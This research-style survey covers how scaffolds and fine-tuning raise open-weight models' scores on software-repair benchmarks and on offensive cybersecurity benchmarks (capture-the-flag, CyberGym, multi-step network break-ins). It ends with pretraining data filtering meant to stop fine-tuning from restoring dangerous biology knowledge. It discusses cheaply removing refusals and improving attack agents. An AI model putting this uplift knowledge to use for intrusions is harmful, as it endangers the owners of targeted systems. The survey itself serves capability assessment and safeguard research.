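The xarray fault was in a helper method further down the chain of calls from `swap_dims`, which returned the original object when it should have made a copy. In one attempt, the model used the open-source scaffold OpenHands and ordinary text search. It took four steps to scroll through one function, was still looking for information at step 40, and failed after 91 steps. In another attempt, the scaffold included a language server, a program that lets a code editor jump from a name to its definition. The model traced the fault at step 22 and finished in 57 steps.

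Results across all 500 tasks are better evidence of the language server's effect than two attempts at one bug. With the weights fixed, it raised MiniMax-M2.1's score from 68.4% to 70.4% and GLM-4.7's from 66.2% to 67.6%. These gains of ten and seven tasks could be luck. After further training to use the language server, SWE-Master scored 61.0% instead of 61.4% but needed 17.5% fewer turns. A model with a shell can already find any line in a project if it has enough turns, so a better search tool mainly reduces the number of turns it needs.

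SWE-Master averaged 111 turns per task. The model processes the growing conversation at every turn, so each task used about 5.5 million input tokens but only 33,000 output tokens. Its score rose as Song and colleagues raised the turn limit from 25 to about 125, then levelled off.

The grading program evaluates only the patch, and the model has no access to the tests. Most of the 500 tasks are small. By human estimates, 194 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, 261 would take up to an hour, and 45 would take longer. With 500 tasks, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so smaller differences between two scaffolds or two rounds of training may be due to chance.

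### Why gpt-oss-120b has scored both 26.0% and 62.4%

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists gpt-oss-120b at 26.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's model card lists the same weights at 62.4%. The lower score comes from mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately plain scaffold whose only tool is a shell. The SWE-bench team uses the same configuration of it for every model and does not tune it to raise scores.

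The reasoning level could account for some of the gap, since OpenAI's 62.4% is for the high level. But the model scored 47.9% at the low level in OpenAI's set-up, so even if the 26.0% came from a run at the low level, the reasoning level would explain only 14.5 points of the 36.4-point gap. The level may matter more in an unfamiliar scaffold. SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard built on newly collected software issues, reported that high reasoning nearly doubled gpt-oss-120b's score in the scaffold it uses for most models.

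*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that, in logs from the plain scaffold, gpt-oss-120b tried 860 times to use `apply_patch`, a tool the scaffold did not have. The model had learned to use `apply_patch` in training, which would explain why it made calls that look like hallucinations. OpenAI also trained the gpt-oss models on its own message format, harmony. Most software for running models converts harmony into a more common format and back, which can garble the output.

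Mavrin then identified the tools that the smaller gpt-oss-20b calls by default, by prompting it without defining any and recording its attempted calls. When asked to list its tools, the model named more than 170, most of them invented, but it consistently called only a few, those for listing folders, searching, opening files, applying patches and running shell commands. With a scaffold that used those tools and the native message format, the model scored 60.4% at the high reasoning level and 53.3% at the medium level, close to OpenAI's published scores of 60.7% and 53.2%.

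The reproduction is convincing, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributes to the larger model's gap. Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together, and did not first measure gpt-oss-20b in the plain scaffold. At the high level, Mavrin also reran attempts that had overflowed the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), which raises the score a little. Other testers' scores for gpt-oss-120b have stayed low, including 33.6% with mini-SWE-agent in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Still, a scaffold mismatch is the most likely main cause of the gap, and an outside tester who relied on mini-SWE-agent would have measured at most about half of the ability OpenAI had already demonstrated.

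### How much scaffolds matter for other models

Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* has the widest set of comparisons with fixed weights. It covers several open-weight models in three scaffolds that programmers use: Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source programs OpenCode and Pi.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.8% | 94.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
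| Mistral Small 4 | 11.8% | 31.8% | 23.2% | 20.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.6% | 32.6% | 23.4% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 63.2% | 54.8% | 65.0% | 10.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 47.2% | 41.0% | 49.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.4% | 64.2% | 69.4% | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |

No scaffold is best for every model. Qwen3.8-27B does well in OpenCode, but its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, does worse there than in Claude Code or Pi. The smallest differences between scaffolds could be due to chance, but the largest could not. A compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B scored 93.6% in OpenCode and 66.0% in Pi, and the full version had similar results. Some of the differences come from crashes. When Mistral Small 4 worked in Claude Code, about one run in ten failed with an error, compared with one in 80 in OpenCode. The scaffold also affects how much computation a model uses. Qwen3.8-27B used 1.9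 million tokens per task in Pi, 2.5 million in OpenCode and 3.4 million in Claude Code, but its score was not highest in Claude Code.

Leading closed models can score higher in a plain scaffold than in their developers' own coding programs. In Vals AI's runs, GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. Runs in the plain scaffold cost more, at $1.92 per task for Opus against $0.67 in Claude Code, which may fully explain its higher scores. On SWE-rebench, however, the common scaffold scored higher and cost less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the problems in that scaffold at $1.12 each, while Claude Code, with the same main model, solved 58.4% at $4.91 each. Claude Code sometimes stops to ask the user a question, which ends an automated run with no patch.

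The fit between a model and its tools seems to matter more than how sophisticated the scaffold is. A poor fit can hide half of a model's ability, while extra tools raise its score by a few points once the fit is good. Developers can get a good fit with an open-weight model by rewriting the scaffold to suit the model, as Mavrin did, or by fine-tuning the model to suit the scaffold.

### The history of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B

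Outside groups took the second route with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose weights were released in November 2024. The table lists the main projects that fine-tuned those weights. Every score except the last is for one attempt per task.

| System | Scaffold | Training added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | mini-SWE-agent | None | 9.0% |
| Unmodified | OpenHands | None | 6.2% |
| SWE-Gym-32B | OpenHands | Supervised fine-tuning | 20.6% |
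| R2E-Gym-32B | R2E-Gym | Supervised fine-tuning | 34.4% |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | OpenHands | Supervised fine-tuning | 38.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | SWE-agent | Supervised fine-tuning | 40.2% |
| SWE-Compressor | OpenHands | Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% |
| SWE-Master | R2E-Gym | Supervised fine-tuning | 57.8% |
| SWE-Master | R2E-Gym | Reinforcement learning as well | 61.4% |
| SWE-Master, best of eight attempts | R2E-Gym | Reinforcement learning as well | 70.8% |

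The rise from 9.0% to 61.4% reflects changes to both the scaffold and the model's weights. Comparing scores within one scaffold helps to separate the two. With OpenHands, scores rose from 6.2% to 20.6%, 38.0% and 57.6% as the training improved, although each project may have adapted OpenHands in its own way. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, a lighter relative of OpenHands, they rose from 34.4% to 61.4%. Most of the single-attempt gain therefore came from changing the weights. In the gpt-oss case, by contrast, OpenAI had already trained the model to use coding tools, and outsiders only had to supply them.

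### The stages of SWE-Master

Song and colleagues began by combining four public collections of practice tasks from other groups. The collections contained about 27,700 tasks, some from real software issues and some with bugs that a program or model had planted. Each task needs a container in which the project runs and its tests work. Many of the planted bugs share a container, so the four collections required about 13,000.

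Two newer open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, then acted as teachers. They attempted each task between 3 and 12 times and solved about 14,900 of them at least once, producing about 52,800 records of successful attempts. Song and colleagues removed records that were very long or contained malformed commands. They also removed every task that the teachers had always solved or always failed, because they considered tasks of middling difficulty the most useful for training. The fine-tuned model scored 57.8% with this difficulty filter, compared with 54.2% when the successful records were chosen at random.

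The final collection held 12,567 records. Elsewhere the paper puts the training data at about 60,000 examples, which may count each record once for each of the five training passes. The score levelled off after about 48,000 examples, so more records of the same kind would probably have added little.

For supervised fine-tuning, Song and colleagues extended the length of text the model could handle from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens so that records of long repairs would fit. They trained the model only on the teachers' reasoning and commands, and not on the container's output, because the model didn't need to learn to imitate things like test logs.

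Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward for each patch that passed all the tests. The training nearly failed because the scaffold didn't submit the model's patch when an attempt ran out of turns or tokens. About a fifth of early attempts ended this way and received no reward, although in 24.3% of them the model had already fixed the bug and gone on writing and rerunning tests. Treating unfinished attempts as failures, or leaving them out of the training, made rewards fall until the training collapsed. Song and colleagues changed the scaffold to submit whatever patch existed at the limit, and gave half credit if it worked.

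The trained model tested and edited more before submitting, and its score rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. This gain of 18 tasks is within the margin of error for a single run, but the same procedure also raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27.6% to 33.4%.

In the last step, a judge model chose among eight attempts at each task. It predicted each patch's test report three times and picked the patch with the best average result. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 76.2% of tasks, and the judge's choices were right on 70.8%. Without the reinforcement learning, choosing among eight attempts scored 70.2%, so the gains from reinforcement learning and selection overlapped almost completely. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's occasional successes more frequent.

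The input to the judge behind the 70.8% included the benchmark's tests, which a programmer with a new bug would not have, and may also have included the correct fix. The judge comes from a companion project by much the same team, and *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the correct fix as part of its input. Song and colleagues do not mention the fix in their account of how SWE-Master used the judge. Even with this help, the judge predicted the real outcome correctly only 72% to 78% of the time, according to the SWE-Master paper. For a new bug, 61.4% is the better guide to what SWE-Master can do, though a judge without access to the answers could add to that.

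*SWE-World* also describes a cheaper way to train agents that needs no containers. A simple sandbox handled reading and editing, while language models predicted the output of each program and test. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 52.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 55.0% after reinforcement learning. Those scores are lower than SWE-Master's, but a small group could get them without building and storing thousands of containers.

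### SWE-TRACE

In April 2026, Han and colleagues at the Chinese phone maker vivo reported similar scores from a different model. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters but uses 3.3 billion for each token, so it needs relatively little computation. Their modified version scored 63.5% with one attempt per task and 71.2% with guided search. They did not report a score for the unmodified model, so the total gain is unknown. The similarly sized Qwen3-32B scored 23.2% in OpenHands.

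Han and colleagues made their own tasks instead of relying on public collections. An AI agent set up 77 software projects in containers, and a language model planted about 140,000 bugs in them, of which 60,000 passed the checks. The team first identified which functions each test ran and planted bugs only in those functions. In a trial on 25 projects, this raised the share of usable bugs from 35.0% to 50.7%.

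The teacher models, Claude and MiniMax 2.5, provided the worked examples. Teacher models often reread files or repeat tests unnecessarily, and a student model trained on their examples learns to do the same. Han and colleagues therefore had the teacher propose several actions at each step, and a checking program that had information about the planted bug kept the most useful one. Training on these shorter records instead of ordinary ones raised the student's score from 56.4% to 59.2% and cut its token use by 29%.

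Han and colleagues also changed the reward used in reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail reward gives a tidy repair and a rambling one the same score, so they added a score for how the model worked, based on a list of expectations for each task, such as which files it should change. A successful attempt always earned more than a failed one, whatever its score on the list. The model reached 61.1% when the reward used test results alone and 63.5% when it also used the list.

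The finished system also used the scoring model as it ran. At each step, the model suggested several actions, the scoring model rated them, and the scaffold carried out only the best. This guided search took 36.5 minutes per task, compared with 22.4 for a single ordinary attempt. Running several complete attempts and choosing among them took 63.8 minutes and scored slightly lower than guided search, at 69.9%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, guided search added only 1.8 points.

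Han and colleagues write that the guide works without access to the answer, but their formula for producing the list of expectations includes the task's test suite as an input. If that suite includes the benchmark's hidden tests, the 71.2% has the same weakness as SWE-Master's 70.8%. The single-attempt scores, 61.4% and 63.5%, do not depend on a judge, and they are close given that the two teams used different models, tasks and scaffolds.

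### Newer teachers

SWE-Master's score largely reflects a year of progress elsewhere, because its teacher models came out about a year after the model they taught. SWE-Gym-32B, which dates from December 2024, a month after the Qwen weights, scored 20.6%, which gives a rough idea of what was possible at the start. The other 41 points of single-attempt gain came later, with better teachers, more tasks and better training methods, and nobody has separated their contributions.

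Some gains don't require newer teacher models. The developers of SA-SWE-32B trained it from Qwen3-32B using reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. It scored 39.4% in OpenHands, 16 percentage points above the unmodified model in the same scaffold. Where the knowledge came from also makes no difference to what the 2024 weights can now do. Reliance on newer teachers is a stronger objection when estimating how much the old weights add when the teachers are already available.

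### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that about a third of the 138 tasks it examined had tests that were too narrow. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. About another fifth of the tasks had tests for features that weren't in the bug report. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes a single fault, but its tests check repairs for three.

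Faults like these should limit how well a model can score without having seen the answers. The audit found serious problems in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which leaves 83.6% without them. Yet by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in Vals AI's runs, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. A strong model may sometimes guess what a test requires, but memory is a likelier explanation for many of these passes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are already close to the maximum.

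SWE-Master's scores are well below that ceiling, and faulty tests would have lowered both its starting and final scores. Leakage is harder to rule out. The teachers may have seen the original fixes and passed on some of that knowledge. Song and colleagues blocked the two commands that reveal a project's history, but they left the network on so that the model could install software, and in principle it could have downloaded a newer release of the same project that contained the fix. Such leakage could plausibly account for several points of the gain, but hardly for 50.

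SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement, has needed repairs too. The Center for AI Safety had to hide each project's history and block access to GitHub, which hosts the original fixes, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI found some leaked tasks in SWE-bench Pro as well, but fewer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### Fresh and longer tasks

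Recent issues are the best protection against leaked answers. SWE-rebench collects new ones every month, and its February 2026 set has 57 problems from 46 projects. The table compares scores on that set with Vals AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 62.8% |
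| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6% | 33.3% |

All but one of these models lost between 7 and 20 points. The new problems may be harder, and the scaffolds differ, so the drops don't measure leakage. But the drops vary enough to change the ranking, with MiniMax M2.5 falling from second place to fifth.

Neither SWE-Master nor SWE-TRACE has a score on SWE-rebench, so their gains on fresh tasks are unknown. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because Cursor's Composer 2, the commercial model built on Kimi K2.5, solved 58.0% of the February problems, while Kimi K2.5 itself solved 58.5%. Composer 2 ran in Cursor's own program and Kimi K2.5 in the common scaffold, and the set has only 57 problems, but a large general improvement should have been visible. However, Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.5 heavily for this kind of work, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder-32B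 could barely do it. More than half of SWE-Master's training records also came from a collection that covers over 1,400 projects, compared with 12 in SWE-bench Verified. Much of SWE-Master's 55-point gain probably carries over to new issues, though perhaps not all of it.

Han and colleagues found that SWE-TRACE's advantage over its baseline was small on tasks that took few tokens and largest on those that took the most, so its training did help with long repairs. But a person could usually fix even these bugs within an hour. In Vals AI's runs, gpt-oss-120b solved 46% of the shortest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but only 14% of the 42 tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours. Only three tasks in the benchmark would take longer than four hours, too few to measure performance on work of that length.

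## Gains on cybersecurity tasks

Cybersecurity agents use the same kind of scaffold as the agents that repair software. Researchers usually test them on capture-the-flag challenges, which began as competitions for people. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program, encrypted file or website. A competitor who finds and exploits the flaw can read the flag and submit it for points.

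Three sets of challenges appear in most of the research. InterCode-CTF has 100 from a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF Bench has 200 from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 from professional competitions. Models score far higher on the high-school set than on the other two.

### Why security tasks suit self-improvement

Repeated attempts and training on successes both depend on a reliable way to check results, and security tasks usually have one. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a program compares the submitted text with the flag, so a wrong answer almost never passes. Wei and colleagues point out that many real attacks have an equally clear result, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't.

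Breaking into systems or finding their flaws can also be profitable. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone takes over $1 billion a year from its victims, and many companies reward researchers who report flaws. An attacker or researcher may therefore be willing to use a lot of computation on a single target. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that each solved target is valuable by itself, even if the same method doesn't work on any other.

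The check is less clear-cut when a model hunts for unknown bugs, because a program can detect a crash but people may still have to work out whether it matters. CyberGym, a benchmark made from real vulnerabilities, came with a trial of this kind. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the trial produced 759 crashes in patched versions of 60 software projects. Only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest versions. The researchers went through those by hand and confirmed nine distinct new vulnerabilities.

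### What $36 of computing bought

Wei and colleagues measured how much someone could improve a security agent on a small budget and without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Song and colleagues later turned into SWE-Master, in a scaffold designed for capture-the-flag challenges. They excluded 10 of the 100 InterCode-CTF challenges as unsolvable, mostly because those challenges relied on servers that no longer existed. Of the remaining 90, they used 54 for practice and 36, with a similar mix of difficulty, for the test.

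The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test challenges with one attempt of up to 20 turns at each. The researchers then allowed a budget of eight GPU-hours on H100 chips, which cost less than $36, and tried changing five things:

1. **The number of attempts** at each challenge.
2. **The number of turns** in each attempt.
3. **The prompt.** After a failed attempt, the model reads the log and writes advice for its next attempt at the same challenge.
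4. **The weights.** The model tries the practice challenges, and the researchers fine-tune it on its own successes, which is called self-training.
5. **The workflow.** The model redesigns the sequence of steps in its scaffold, and the researchers keep the design that does best on the practice challenges.

Rewriting the prompt worked best. It raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to over 81%. The appendix to the paper counts the challenges that the agent failed to solve under each method, which gives a more detailed picture:

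| Change | Unsolved before, out of 36 | Unsolved after | Needs a target that can be reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts instead of one | 15.1 | 7.0 | Yes |
| Prompt rewriting, ten attempts | 16.2 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 30 turns instead of 20 | 16.2 | 15.1 | No |
| Workflow redesign, two rounds | 16.2 | 13.2 | No |
| Self-training, five passes through the data | 16.2 | 16.8 | No |

The figures are averages, and the starting numbers differ because they come from different samples of runs. Ten attempts with a rewritten prompt solved slightly more challenges than ten plain attempts, so most of the gain probably came from repeated attempts.

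Self-training used only 33 successful records. In the paper's main results, the model trained for five passes beat the original on the test challenges at every number of attempts. Training for ten passes raised the single-attempt score on the practice challenges but lowered the many-attempt scores on both sets, because the model's attempts became too similar. The ten-pass model also got stuck repeating one command about twice as often. However, neither length of training reduced the number of unsolved challenges. With 36 test challenges, a small improvement can easily disappear between samples of runs, so these results are weak evidence that self-training helped.

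The experiment understates what an attacker could do in one respect, because Wei and colleagues excluded stronger teacher models and other outside knowledge. But the challenges were at high-school level, and a large gain on easy challenges is not good evidence of a similar gain on hard ones. With 20 turns and one attempt, the same agent solved only about 3% of NYU CTF Bench and 6% of Cybench.

### Targets that can and cannot be reset

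Repeated attempts and prompt rewriting work only if the agent can return to the same starting point after a failure. Wei and colleagues call settings that allow this "non-stateful", meaning they can be reset. Someone who has copied a program to their own computer can restore it as often as they like, but a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords can't be reset this way, because each failure changes what the next attempt can do.

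Pass@k is the right measure of success when the target can be reset, but only the first attempt counts when it cannot.

An agent with only one attempt can take more turns, and its user can improve the weights and workflow beforehand on practice targets, but these changes brought much smaller gains than repeated attempts. Extra turns stopped helping at 40, and the redesigned workflow helped the agent solve about three more of the 36 challenges. Self-training took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, including the practice attempts and the final test, while the full budget would have allowed up to 33 plain attempts at each challenge. Most of the 40% gain therefore applies only to targets that can be reset.

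An attacker who learns enough about a live system to build a copy can practise on that copy, though it may differ from the original in ways that affect the attack.

### Training on solved challenges

Competitors often publish write-ups of how they solved a challenge, and two projects at Amazon used these to train open models. The original challenges are often no longer available, so *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang et al., 2025) simulated them. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the competitor. A second copy, given the write-up, played the computer by inventing realistic output and offered a hint when the competitor was stuck. The researchers kept the records that ended with the right flag and fine-tuned several models on 9,464 of them.

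Much the same group rebuilt 658 real challenges in containers for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). Two open models attempted the challenges, with matching write-ups as hints where these existed. Their attempts produced only 486 training records, but each came from commands that had actually run. Both projects removed material that overlapped with the test sets.

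| Test set | Qwen3-32B, unmodified | Trained on Cyber-Zero records | Trained on CTF-Dojo records |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school, 91 usable challenges) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university, 192) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (professional, 40) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The two trained models differ by five challenges overall, which could be chance. So a few hundred real records worked about as well as thousands of simulated ones. Both models also beat DeepSeek-V3, which scored 30.3% overall even though it had helped produce the training records. This is probably because the write-ups added human knowledge that DeepSeek-V3 did not have when it took the test.

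The gains on harder challenges are large in relative terms but small in number. After Cyber-Zero training, the model solved seven of 40 professional challenges, up from two. High-school challenges still made up 75 of the 108 it solved.

Training models to repair software did not make them better at security tasks. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that did well on SWE-bench Verified, solved 12.7% of the security challenges, while an unmodified Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. A 7-billion-parameter relative of SWE-agent-LM-32B solved none, because it no longer followed instructions outside its speciality. After Cyber-Zero training, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 26.3% and the smaller model solved 16.7%. A fine-tuned model that does badly on security tests may therefore still have much of the ability in its weights.

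### Scaffolds that revise themselves

Both Amazon projects built on EnIGMA, a scaffold that lets a model work interactively with security tools such as a debugger or a connection to a remote server. Zhuo and colleagues report that the scaffold did well only with leading closed models, because most open models of the time were poor at planning and using tools.

By 2026, open models could improve their own scaffolds. Fan and colleagues started with a simple scaffold and did not change the model's weights. After each failed attempt, the model summarised the log, diagnosed what had gone wrong and wrote several revised scaffolds. It could change the instructions, the rules for running commands, how the scaffold filtered output, and a library of notes on techniques. The most promising versions went on to the next round, with a limit of 16 runs in total per target.

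The fair comparison is with 16 attempts using the original scaffold. The table shows averages for four models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

| Test | One attempt | 16 plain attempts | Up to 16 runs with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 19.3% | 25.7% | 38.1% |
| AutoPenBench (33 simulated break-ins) | 32.4% | 44.7% | 65.9% |
| CVE-Bench (40 real flaws), no description of the flaw | 14.9% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
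| CVE-Bench, with a description | 18.9% | 30.6% | 37.5% |

Across all the tests, revision scored 13.6 points higher than 16 plain attempts and used 17.5% fewer tokens. Additional plain attempts soon helped little, raising the score by an average of only 1.4 points between the fourth and the sixteenth. Revision solved many more targets with the same number of runs, so this plateau did not mark the limit of what the models could do.

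Prompt rewriting barely beat plain repetition in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Fan and colleagues used newer models, revised much more of the scaffold and kept several versions of it at a time, and any of these differences could explain their larger gain. Two of their test sets are small, and one target on CVE-Bench changes the score by 2.5 points. The method also depends on targets that can be reset, since the agent may fail 15 times before it succeeds.

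### Finding and repairing flaws in real software

According to *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), capture-the-flag challenges are tidier than real software, and skills learned on them transfer poorly to it. Several 2026 projects therefore trained models on real codebases.

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain, from fine-tuning Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. It tests the model on CyberGym, which contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The model receives the code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. An automatic check then tests whether the input crashes the software from before the official repair but not the repaired version.

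Yang and colleagues collected their training records from GLM-5.2, a newer open model, and gave it a written guide to analysing vulnerabilities. With the guide, GLM-5.2 solved 46.5% of the tasks in 15 minutes each, compared with 43.3% in an hour without it. The fine-tuned Qwen model, OpenAegis, did not receive the guide during the test but followed much the same procedure. Fine-tuning raised its score from 29.6% to 58.1% with the same scaffold and a one-hour limit. The training closely resembled the test, because some of the practice tasks and some of CyberGym's tasks came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's bug-finding service for open-source projects.

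The comparison with the original Qwen model is more reliable than any ranking against other models. OpenAegis beat GLM-5.2 by nearly 15 points in this set-up, but GLM-5.1, an earlier model, scored 68.7% on CyberGym in a different scaffold. Scores also depend heavily on how much information the test provides about each flaw. One model's score differed fivefold between the least and most informative versions of the benchmark, according to noze.

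Lbath and colleagues trained models to repair vulnerabilities, a defensive skill. They had AI agents plant 1,034 vulnerabilities in 80 real projects, checked that each one could be triggered, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 31B on records of successful repairs. Its score on SEC-bench, a set of 150 repair tasks, rose from 58.0% to 72.7% with records from the closed model GPT-5.4-mini, and to 64.7% with records of its own repairs. This is better evidence for self-training than the 33-record experiment, because the test was larger and two smaller Gemma models also improved with records from Gemma 4 31B. The training used LoRA adapters and a single GPU.

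All the planted flaws were in C and C++ code. On PatchEval, which covers Python, JavaScript and Go, the strongest version of Gemma 4 31B improved only from 12.2% to 14.8%. The 12-billion-parameter model gained more, from 3.9% to 12.8%, so the training carried over to other languages, but unevenly.

### GLM-5 and GLM-5.1

Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 come from the same pre-trained model, so comparing them shows how much post-training alone can change security ability. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared how well open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Opus found bugs. Most open models trailed Opus on harder software, although a good scaffold closed much of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. Iozzo concluded that post-training matters more than architecture.

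The public CyberGym leaderboard shows a similar difference. In Claude Code, GLM-5 scored 43.2% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7%, a difference of about 380 tasks, which is far too large to be chance. However, Z.ai submitted both results and may have used different settings for each. GLM-5.1 may also work better with Claude Code, as gpt-oss did with the tools it had learned to use. The comparison cannot separate better tool use from better security knowledge, but either would help someone find bugs.

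A test of GLM-5 at release would have missed about 25 points that further post-training could add. Z.ai had its own data and a large budget, but the similar gain from OpenAegis suggests that outside groups with enough computing power can make comparable gains. Z.ai acknowledged in August 2026 that it could not control how people modify its newer GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

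Even a good scaffold helps only if the model can follow it. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos) describes a bug-finding workflow that ran with GLM-5.1 but not with a smaller, distilled Qwen 3.5 model. People who can run only small models may therefore gain much less from a published scaffold than the best results suggest.

### Long network exercises

Breaking into a company's network takes many steps that depend on one another. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tests this with an exercise called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across about 20 simulated machines. It estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish. NIST, the American standards agency, ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on the exercise ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The model reached step 17 on average and finished once. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11.

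These scores come from different models, so they do not measure how much modification improves a model. None of the training or scaffold studies described above reports scores from before and after modification on an exercise this long, so it is unknown how well their gains carry over to such exercises.

Fine-tuning and scaffolds may improve open-weight models' performance on long cybersecurity tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's long attack scenarios, and that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never completed a whole scenario. Irregular attributes the remaining gap between open and closed models more to reliability and efficiency over long runs than to basic security knowledge. Fine-tuning often improves reliability, and scaffolds can help a model keep track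 of its work. In the OpenAegis tests, using the scaffold to condense the record of an attempt when it grew too long raised the score on the longest tasks from 40.2% to 48.7%.

Small improvements in reliability could have a large combined effect, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 93% to 98% would let a model finish about half of its runs instead of one in ten. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. Kimi K3 also solved none of Irregular's open-ended tasks on real software, where it may lack more than reliability.

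An attacker on a live network would also lose the advantage of being able to start again. If each run had a 10% chance of success, someone who could reset the exercise freely would have about a 65% chance of finishing it within ten runs, while an attacker whose first failure alerted the defenders would have only a 10% chance.

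## Attempts to limit what fine-tuning can add

Refusals are easy to remove, so a developer who wants an open-weight model to stay safe in a dangerous field has to keep the model's ability in that field low. Researchers have tried to do this by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the pre-training data and by training a finished model to resist later changes. Most of their experiments concern biology.

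### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how much material about biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data. The researchers first flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list of key terms, then used a small classifier to identify which of these were actually about the subject. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pre-training documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

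The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

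The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protections added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the protections added after pre-training.

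Researchers disagree about how much security this gives. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result as showing that about 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs roughly $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted 10,000 steps of training, but agree that this is not much in absolute terms. The disagreement matters little for the cost, because even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500.

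Data is probably the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on an existing research dataset, whose makers had spent over $200,000 on the data and its accompanying tests. Someone without such a dataset would have to find and clean the material, and text about real weapons may be harder to get than a harmless stand-in.

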